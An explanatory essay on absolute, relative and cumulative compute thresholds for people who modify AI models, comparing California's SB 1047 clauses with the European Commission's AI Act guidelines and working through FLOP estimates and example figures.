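# Absolute and relative compute thresholds for modified AI models

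## What a threshold for modifications has to decide

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff that sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act contains one, aimed mainly at companies that train large models from scratch. But many models are made by taking an existing model, training it further or altering it in some other way, and releasing the result. Lawmakers have to decide when the person or organisation that does this, the modifier, takes on legal duties for the changed model. An absolute threshold sets the same fixed number of computing operations for every modifier. A relative threshold sets a fraction of the operations used to train the original, or base, model. Some researchers would rather look at how the model's behaviour changed than at compute.

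### How people change a trained model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). This is expensive. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B and that runs at that level usually last two to four months. The result is a file that anyone who holds it can keep changing. If the developer publishes the file, anyone with suitable hardware can modify the model.

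Continued pre-training resumes pre-training with more raw text, often in one language or from one field such as medicine, so that the model picks up knowledge the first run did not supply. Supervised fine-tuning needs much less data and uses requests paired with good answers, from which the model learns to respond in that manner. The line between the two is blurry. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. A law that exempted "fine-tuning" by name would encourage modifiers to call all their training fine-tuning, which is one reason to use a numerical threshold instead.

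Low-rank adapters fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training a small add-on. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, the add-on is the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. The adapted model uses the original table plus that product. Only the thin tables need training. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, fewer than 1% as many as the original table, and they fit in a small file that other people can attach to their own copy of the base model.

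In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rates them. The procedure may be a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics, a simple check of the final result. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do a lot of this training themselves before release. All training after the large initial run, whatever the method, is usually called post-training.

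Distillation and merging both draw on more than one model. In distillation, a modifier trains a "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the student is an existing model, distillation modifies it, but most of what it gains comes from compute that someone else used to train the teacher. In merging, a modifier combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. Merging involves no training, so it uses almost no compute, even when the original models took a lot of compute to train.

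### Counting operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. In this field, FLOP means a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, convert one to the other: an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. That assumes the chip runs at full speed, but in real training runs chips reach 20% to 60% of it.

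Nobody has to watch the chips to get an estimate. For most language models a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N covers only those.)

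Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of examples takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One A100 would need a little over four hours at full speed, or about eleven hours at 40% of full speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight million times as much. Erben and colleagues compared that figure with a detailed count that includes the extra compute that long texts require. The detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%, which is small compared with the factors of ten that separate legal thresholds.

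FLOP measure the work done during training, not how much the model changes. A modifier who uses an adapter may train fewer than 1% as many parameters as in a full fine-tune, but still uses around two thirds of the compute on the same data. This is because each frozen weight still takes part in the calculation, at about four operations per token instead of six.

### Why there has to be a trigger

Someone must be responsible for the modified model, and the original developer is often poorly placed to take that role. It tested the weights before they were changed and, if it published them, may never learn that a particular modified version exists. The modifier chose the new data and knows what they were for.

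But the duties are heavy. Under the AI Act, a model's provider must meet the legal duties attached to it. The strictest duties apply to providers of systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with capabilities at the level of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. These providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A large laboratory has the staff to do this, but a hobbyist with one rented chip doesn't, and a great many people who modify models have resources closer to the hobbyist's.

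The *Models* page of Hugging Face, the main public hub for open models, listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. That total includes both originals and derivatives, but derivatives of the popular families are also counted separately. The largest of these counts is for Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. By the start of December there were more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year, according to Hugging Face figures that the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes.

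These counts overstate the number of people who trained anything, because they include quantisations, which are copies that store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on the hub. One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 derivatives across five generations. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantisations. Most uploads also have few users. By the summer of 2026, 85.6% of the hub's public models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Even after generous allowance for quantisations and little-used models, a duty on every fine-tune would fall on tens of thousands of people, and no regulator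 has the staff to review their work.

Heim and Koessler concluded from this in 2024 that regulators should count only pre-training compute, partly because people fine-tune the same model many times, often far from its developer, and re-measuring it each time would be impractical. They also argued that fine-tuning compute was too small to matter, usually around 1% of pre-training compute and, excluding a small robotics model, at most 14% in the cases they knew of. The first argument has held up well, but the second was soon out of date. Within a year, Erben and colleagues were citing an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had put about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training. When post-training can be that large, excluding all of it leaves out some substantial work, so regulators have to decide which post-training to count.

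### Three rules, written out

Write B for base compute, the FLOP that trained the base model, and M for modification compute, the FLOP of the modification alone. Let A be a number of FLOP that lawmakers choose, and f a fraction that they choose. Duties begin when:

- M > A, under a fixed threshold
- M > f × B, under a relative threshold
- B + M > A, under a cumulative threshold

A need not be the same number in the first and third rules. Each of the three rules has appeared in a bill, a law or official guidelines. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use a relative threshold, with f set at one third. The Act's own threshold of 10^25 FLOP is cumulative, since it applies to the total computation used for training.

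A relative threshold depends on the compute used to train the base model, while a fixed threshold does not. If the fixed threshold is A = 10^24 FLOP and the relative threshold is f = 1/3 of base compute B, a modifier who spends 10^23 FLOP has no duties under the fixed rule, whatever the base model. The relative rule imposes duties only if base compute was below 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The two thresholds are equal at B = A/f, here 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The relative threshold is stricter for smaller base models, and the fixed threshold is stricter for larger ones. Much of the dispute between the two designs is about whether to worry more about modifications of smaller or larger base models.

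Unlike the first two rules, the cumulative rule measures the finished model's total compute, regardless of who did the work. With A at 10^25 FLOP, someone who starts from a base model of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the threshold by adding 10^23, while someone who starts from 10^24 has to add ninety times as much. When the base model is already above the threshold, every modification satisfies the inequality, even the afternoon's work on one chip in the example above. Taken literally, the rule would make everyone who modifies a very large open model the provider of a systemic-risk model. For those base models, lawmakers need a further condition on M, so they still have to choose between the first two rules.

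Absolute and relative thresholds can be combined. For the compute threshold in the 2023 US executive order, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning towards the total only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. A modified model would then come under the order through its fine-tuning if M > 0.15 × B and B + M > A, where M is the fine-tuning compute, B is the original training compute and A is the order's threshold. This rule excludes both trivial fine-tunes and small models.

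A family tree like Granite's also makes B ambiguous. For a fifth-generation model, base compute could mean IBM's original run alone, or that run plus all the compute that intermediate modifiers added. The ambiguity matters in practice, since 7% of downloads on the hub went to models at least two rounds of modification away from their origin, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025).

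### Relative to which model?

People also use "relative threshold" for another proposal, which has little to do with modifiers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call it "frontier-connected". It compares new models with the largest training run to date. If that run used L FLOP, a regulator might cover every new model whose total training compute exceeds L/10. Erben and colleagues discuss much the same idea as a "dynamic" threshold.

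A relative threshold is meant to keep the regulator's workload steady as the industry scales up. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They forecast that the number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would rise to a median of 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306.

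A relative threshold, f × B, is a fixed fraction f of the base model's compute B, so it differs between base models but does not change over time. A frontier-connected threshold is the same for every developer on a given day, but changes as larger models are trained. In the paper's data, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the frontier-connected threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For a developer modifying a model of 10^22 FLOP, a relative threshold of one third would be about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times lower.

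### Why compute at all

Heim and Koessler set out what has become the standard case for compute thresholds. Training compute correlates with general capability. Researchers have measured regularities, called scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. A developer can estimate compute from the planned model size and data before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Outsiders can check how much compute was used, because companies that rent out chips can see roughly how much computation a customer ran without seeing the model or its data. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts most small actors. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Tests of those models then help determine which safeguards they need.

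Most of the evidence for that first point comes from pre-training. Heim and Koessler saw "no empirical basis" for requirements that rest on cumulative compute, because the scaling laws describe performance as a function of pre-training compute alone. They also cited estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, later recommended instead counting by default all computation that directly contributes to the final model's weights, because pre-training's dominance might not last. That may well be the better accounting rule, but it doesn't supply a scaling law for cumulative compute. Apart from continued pre-training, all of a modifier's compute goes into post-training, where the link between FLOP and capability is least well established.

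## The case for a fixed cutoff

If compute is only a rough guide to what a modification adds, a rule based on it should at least be easy to apply, and a fixed threshold is about as easy as such a rule can be. Modifiers estimate the FLOP of their own run and compare it with a number in the law. They don't need to know the base model's training compute, which many developers don't disclose. A high enough threshold also exempts small actors.

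A relative threshold can also exempt very large runs, and the exempt runs get larger as base models grow. Suppose a company trains a 10^27 FLOP base model for another 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is twice the 10^26 FLOP at which California's legislators wanted to start regulating models trained from scratch. Under a relative threshold of 25%, the company would have no duties, because its run is only 20% of base compute. It is hard to see why a 10^26 FLOP run from random weights should get a safety review if a run twice as large, starting from one of the most capable models in existence, does not. A fixed threshold of, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cover the larger run whatever it started from.

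### California's clause

That figure comes from Senate Bill 1047, the main legislative example of a fixed threshold for modifications. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to reduce the risk of "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage that an AI model causes or makes possible. In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the duties attach to "covered models", and a model could become one in two ways:

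- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.
- Someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a compute cost above $10 million.

"Fine-tuning" here meant adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". This broad definition covered continued pre-training as well as supervised fine-tuning, so a modifier couldn't avoid it by calling the work something else. It excluded merging, however strong the merged model, because merging doesn't expose the model to new data.

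A modifier who crossed the threshold would have become a developer under the bill. Before starting the run, they would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol that described how they would test for critical harms. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Since several of these duties applied before training, the modifier would have had to know in advance whether the run would cross the threshold, which they could tell from the planned FLOP count.

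Below the cutoff, the base model's developer remained responsible for modified versions and had to take reasonable care that they did not pose unreasonable risks. The cutoff therefore determined who was responsible for a modified model, which gave base developers a reason to prefer a low one. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it was 30% of base compute for the smallest covered model but only 3% for a base model trained with 10^27 FLOP, so developers of larger models could hand over responsibility after a modification that was smaller relative to the base model.

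The clause did not fully deliver the two main benefits claimed for a fixed threshold. A modifier still had to know whether the base model was covered, but this mattered only to someone about to spend more than $10 million on compute, who could presumably find out. The more serious gap concerned large runs on smaller base models. Someone who used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a base model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP had not fine-tuned a covered model, and the definition did not make clear whether the base model's compute counted towards the 10^26 threshold. California's later law on frontier models removes this doubt by adding the compute for original training and later fine-tuning together, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

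### From a quarter to a constant

SB 1047 did not originally set a fixed cutoff. Under the version of 16 May 2024, a developer could alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists this flaw among the bill's real problems. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how a company could train an existing model ten times longer and still call the result a derivative. The flaw also hurt base developers, who would have been liable for models that other people had mostly trained.

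The amendments of 5 June fixed this with a relative threshold. Under the text the California Legislature published that day, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute "used to train the original model". In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the change, which was close to one he had suggested. He reasoned that below 25% the original developer did most of the work and should bear the consequences.

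Modifiers can't calculate a quarter of the original developer's compute without knowing the total, so the amendments also required developers to give them enough information to tell whether they had exceeded the threshold. As Mowshowitz put it, developers would have to reveal how many FLOP they had used, "so we can divide by four".

The relative threshold lasted about two weeks. For a hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a marked-up text that replaces the 25% clause with a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and the bill's next version followed on 20 June. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), discusses at some length why the new number might need updating but does not explain why the committee dropped the percentage.

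The committee seems to have meant to keep roughly the same cutoff. A quarter of the smallest covered model's compute is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the committee described the new figure, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as nearly a third of the original compute. The old and new rules give the same cutoff for a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. For larger base models, the change lowered the amount of compute at which a modifier became responsible. It also let modifiers find their own cutoff without the base developer's figures, which is a good reason for the switch, whether or not it was the committee's reason.

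A later amendment dealt with unknown histories more openly. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that an open model may have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, so the amendments would count only the compute that a modifier had personally used. Someone who downloads a model that has already been modified several times would then not need to find out how much compute earlier modifiers used. The drawback is that ten modifiers could each add 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in turn, or 2.9 × 10^26 in all, without any of them becoming responsible. Calvin expected ordinary common-law standards to deal with people who coordinated their runs to evade the rule, but this leaves unplanned chains of modifications unaddressed.

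### The ten-million-dollar floor

The $10 million test also dates from August 2024. Calvin presented it as protection for open-source development, since anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no obligations and no agency could change the figure. The legislators specified a dollar amount instead of relying on FLOP to track spending.

At 2024 prices the floor made no difference. Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. On those figures, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost between $21 million and $33 million, so anyone who reached the FLOP number had already passed the floor. But the price of compute falls. If p is the price of one FLOP, the effective cutoff was

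the larger of 3 × 10^25 and $10 million ÷ p

The dollar and compute cutoffs for modifiers are equal when 10^26 FLOP costs about $33 million, a little under half of Clark's lower estimate. Below that price, each halving doubles the compute that a modifier can use without taking on duties. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected prices to fall past that point by January 2027. As prices fell further, the base model's $100 million test would also replace its compute test as the effective cutoff. If the dollar tests set both cutoffs and both runs paid the same prices, the cutoff for modifiers would have been 10% of the smallest covered model's compute instead of 30%.

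The bill's fixed FLOP threshold would have become a fixed dollar threshold, which the state would adjust for inflation. A dollar threshold exempts small modifiers more reliably than a FLOP threshold because it tracks what they can afford. But as compute gets cheaper, it also exempts larger and larger runs, so the rule is less certain to catch every very large one. It is also a little harder to apply, because the modifier has to estimate a market price as well as a FLOP count.

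The dollar test also seems to have introduced a drafting error. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "derivative" of a covered model if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a $5,000 fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, and it isn't clear that anyone was responsible for it. Mowshowitz read the bill as making the original developer responsible for such fine-tunes, which was surely the intention.

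The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting in his veto message that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models.

### Europe's proposal of April 2025

The European Union went the other way and started with fixed numbers. In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asked for comments on how it planned to interpret the AI Act. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) starts from a threshold for general-purpose models as such. The office would presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. It based the number on models with a billion parameters, which typically take about that much to train. (By the usual formula, 10^22 FLOP is enough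 to train a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens.)

The office set the thresholds for modifications at one third of the legal thresholds, or roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the duties that apply to every general-purpose model and roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the extra duties on systemic-risk models. The consultation paper includes both values in its rules on when a developer's changes to its own model produce a new one. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) and *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* (Pinsent Masons, 2025) report the same values for outside modifiers.

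These thresholds were constants, even though they were expressed as a fraction. A modifier faced the same threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP whether the base model had taken 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP to train. In its final guidelines of July 2025, the Commission kept the one-third fraction but applied it to the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

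The AI Office said it used compute for legal certainty. It conceded that training compute was "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but judged benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably. It also wanted a criterion that potential providers could easily check, because many organisations would have to work out whether the rules applied to them. The office made this argument about models in general, but it applies more strongly to modifiers, who are more numerous than original developers and mostly have fewer lawyers.

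Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called FLOP a flawed measure and thought it unclear how the Commission would audit the compute behind a model, or what that compute indicated about the model's risk. His point about auditing is fair, but it favours a fixed threshold over a relative one, because a relative threshold also requires the auditor to establish the base model's compute.

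Above the lower threshold, a modifier had to comply only for the modification itself, for example by adding the changes to the original technical documentation. Above the higher threshold, the systemic-risk duties applied to the whole model. Both thresholds created rebuttable presumptions, so a modifier could present evidence that the duties should not apply.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the higher fixed cutoff also applied only if the base was already presumed to be a systemic-risk model; otherwise, the Act's cumulative threshold of 10^25 FLOP applied. This produces an odd jump in the amount of further compute that triggers the extra duties. On a base of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, they begin after a further 5 × 10^23. On a base of 1.1 × 10^25, which is probably more capable, they begin after 3.3 × 10^24, more than six times as much.

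How well a fixed cutoff protects small actors depends on how high it is set. The table converts the European and Californian cutoffs into money, using Clark's two price estimates, and into computing time on one A100 chip running at 40% of full speed.

| Fixed threshold | FLOP | Approximate cost at 2024 prices | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10^21 | $2,300 to $3,700 | 10 months |
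| EU proposal, systemic-risk models | 3.3 × 10^24 | $2.3 million to $3.7 million | 850 years |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | $21 million to $33 million | 7,600 years |

Even a small organization could reach the lowest of these thresholds. A server with eight A100s would get there in under six weeks by training a model of 8 billion parameters on about 70 billion tokens. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu told European companies that no publicly available model met either of the modification thresholds. That is plausible for the higher threshold but doubtful for the lower one, since 70 billion tokens is a modest amount for continued pre-training. A cutoff that costs a few thousand dollars to reach does track spending, but it covers small firms and university groups, which the European proposal protected mainly by requiring little of them once they crossed it.

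### Cheap changes and ageing numbers

The main objection to a fixed threshold is that it misses modifications that use little compute but change a model a lot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised this objection to its own amendment. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times less data. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety while others were free to add nearly a third of its training compute.

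The comparison is inexact, because the change after 100 examples may be only a new tone or format. Still, changes that take little compute can matter for safety. Even Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, a hostile commentary on the bill, grants that anyone can currently subvert the safety protections of an open model. But a relative threshold of 25% would miss these modifications too, so they are an objection to compute thresholds in general and give no reason to prefer a relative one.

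Becoming outdated is a bigger problem for fixed thresholds than for relative ones. As training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute, so a threshold that once marked a serious modification becomes too high. A threshold can also become too low. The committee imagined a future in which the regulator wasted its time on models of 10^26 FLOP that were harmless compared with models of 10^29.

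Defenders of fixed thresholds answer that the number is only a first filter and that regulators can update it. The first point was largely true of SB 1047. Modifications below the cutoff were still covered indirectly, because the base developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests accounted for later modifications by others. A high cutoff therefore spares small modifiers partly by leaving the work with the original developer. Hyperdimensional complained that developers of open models would have to take every reasonable step to stop other people's fine-tunes from enabling a critical harm, even if those steps made the model perform worse.

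The second half became less true as the bill went on. In June the committee gave a new state body the power to reset both FLOP numbers by regulation from 2027, in line with technological developments, scientific literature and international standards. The dollar floor then limited that power. Mowshowitz pointed out that once the floor was the binding condition, the agency could raise the cutoff but no longer lower it. If researchers had shown that a $50,000 modification could make a covered model dangerous, only a new statute could have made the modifier responsible. Calvin favored this permanence because it meant that smaller runs would never create obligations. But legislators can't promise both that small runs will never count and that the cutoff will change with the evidence. They chose the first promise, which open-source developers probably cared about more.

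California has since moved further away from letting regulators update its rules. Its 2025 law gives no agency the power to adjust who is covered and relies instead on yearly recommendations to the Legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The European thresholds for modifiers are easier to revise because they are in non-binding guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite without new legislation. The EU AI Office warned in April 2025 that its approach to distinguishing a new model from a new version was "especially likely to change", and within three months the Commission had dropped the fixed values for modifiers.

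## The case for a fraction of the base model's compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* replaced the values in the April proposal with a fraction of the base model's compute. They were published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, this raised the cutoff from about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23, a hundred times as much.

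The fraction is a proxy for a vaguer test of whether a model has changed significantly. The AI Act accepts that modifying a model can create a new one, but it doesn't define when this happens. The Commission based its approach on the Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after an important change to its original performance, purpose or type. Under the Commission's approach, modifiers of AI models become providers only if they cause a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the base model's compute is an "indicative criterion" for such a change. In principle, a modifier above that cutoff could still argue that the model had changed little, and the Commission could find a significant change below it.

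The European Commission is more definite in its answers to common questions, where it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small modifier can probably rely on this threshold, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Equal treatment of large and small models

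The Commission's main argument for a fraction, in paragraph 66 of the guidelines, is that training a larger model on the same new data takes more compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose two modifiers each have the same 20 billion tokens of medical text. One uses it to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^10) = 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The other trains a 400-billion-parameter model, which takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, fifty times as much. It would be odd for the law to treat only the second as having made a new model, since both used the same data in the same way.

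A fixed threshold can produce that result. Under the April proposal's threshold of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the first modifier could have used 69 billion tokens before becoming a provider, and the second only 1.4 billion. A threshold set as a fraction of the base model's compute removes this difference if both base models were trained on the same amount of data. If each developer used 15 trillion tokens, base compute was 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the larger, and training on the medical text adds 0.13% to either.

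The Commission also argues that a fraction should not discourage people from modifying small models, because although a small model's cutoff is lower in FLOP, any given modification also takes less compute. This is a fair answer for someone with a fixed amount of data, since switching to a larger base model wouldn't help them stay below the cutoff, but not for someone with a fixed amount of compute. For example, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is 42% of base compute for the smaller model above and less than 1% for the larger, so a modifier using that much would have duties only if they chose the smaller model.

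### What the fraction measures

A little algebra shows how far the argument goes. Let N be the number of parameters, D the tokens that the original developer used and d the tokens that the modifier adds. If the modifier trains all the parameters,

M / B ≈ (6 × N × d) / (6 × N × D) = d / D

Because the parameter count cancels, a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. Training an adapter takes only about two thirds of the compute per token, so a modifier who uses one can train on about half as many tokens as the original developer before crossing it. The model's size doesn't affect the result, as the Commission intended, but the length of its original training matters a great deal.

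An annex to the Commission's guidelines lists eight unnamed models to support the claim that training a model with about a billion parameters on a lot of data takes around 10^23 FLOP. It gives the number of training tokens for six of them, all language models. The last column of the table shows a third of each model's token count.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Base compute (FLOP) | Tokens a modifier can add |
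|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 1.1 trillion |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 12 trillion |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6 trillion |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 12 trillion |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 4 trillion |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.3 trillion |

Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C, but its modifier reaches the cutoff after 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with 12 trillion for Model C's. Model A falls just short of the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission expects a model to be general-purpose, so the rule might not apply to it. Models D and E both exceed that threshold and are nearly the same size, but E's modifier can add twice as much training as D's before reaching the cutoff.

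The rule therefore treats models of different sizes alike, but not models trained on different amounts of text. That may be defensible, because a model already trained on 36 trillion tokens may need more new text before it changes noticeably. A trillion tokens would then change Model A more than Model C. But the Commission doesn't argue this, and paragraph 66 is only about parameters. If a trillion tokens changes both models about equally, modifiers who pick a base model trained on more text can change it more before reaching the threshold.

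The token count also doesn't quite measure how much distinct text a model was trained on. Model G's developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion. Training Model G once on 61 billion entirely new tokens would double the amount of distinct text used to train it, with 0.6% of the base model's compute.

A fixed number of tokens would be a more natural trigger than a fraction of compute for the duties to provide a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission defends its cutoff partly on the expectation that a modification above it will have used a lot of data, which would justify both duties. But copyright holders care how much of their work someone used, whatever its ratio to earlier training. A modifier could train Model C on 10 trillion tokens from the web, 28% of the original amount, without having to provide either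 document.

### Why one third

The Commission gives no calculation or experiment to support the number. It says only that it expects a model to change significantly when a modifier uses that much compute. In April, the EU AI Office had expected the same at its fixed threshold, which was 0.3% of base compute for a 10^24 FLOP model. By July the figure was 33%. A change that is significant at 0.3% will presumably still be significant at 33%, but the two figures can't both mark the point at which a change becomes significant. California's short-lived clause used 25%, and Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed 15%.

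For systemic-risk models, the Commission argues more convincingly that the original provider can't foresee how such a large modification will change the risks, so the provider's assessment can't cover them. This reasoning supports a threshold set as a fraction of the base model's compute fairly well. A developer can allow for customers who fine-tune its model on a few thousand examples, but it can hardly test in advance for another company's training run a third the size of its own. However, the argument would support 10% or 50% equally well, and it assumes that a developer can foresee what smaller modifications will do.

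The exact fraction mattered less in 2025 because the Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold. It describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and expects more people to meet it as modifications use more compute. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier has to train on another 5 trillion to reach the threshold, which is more than the whole training run of Model A. In practice, most people who fine-tune models are not providers under the rule.

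### When base compute is unknown

The guidelines normally set the cutoff at a third of the base model's compute, but that compute may be unpublished. If a modifier can't be expected to know the base model's compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a base model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

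So April's fixed thresholds remain as a default. The lower one, now 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is ten times higher than before because the Commission had raised its threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It had concluded that some of the small models behind the earlier figure were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent the models that the Act should cover. At the 2024 prices used above, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $23,000 to $37,000.

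Modifiers could often need the fallback. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. If specialists can't tell whether those 126 models exceed the threshold, many modifiers will have trouble too. Developers also have reasons to keep the figure private. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls training compute potentially "highly sensitive information". It notes that the draft code of practice at the time would have had developers disclose the figure to the authorities but not to modifiers.

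A modifier who doesn't know the base model's training compute usually faces a lower cutoff than one who does. The fallback cutoff is a third of 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP, depending on the class of model, and those figures are roughly the lowest base compute in each class. For a base model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the actual compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fallback is forty times lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the base compute. For an open model, this mostly means finding out how many tokens the developer used, since the parameters can be counted from the file.

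The drawback is that a developer that keeps its token count secret lowers the cutoff for everyone who builds on its model, without any disadvantage to itself. California's 25% clause came with a requirement that developers give modifiers the information they needed, but the European guidelines leave modifiers to deal with the missing information on their own.

### What a modifier takes on

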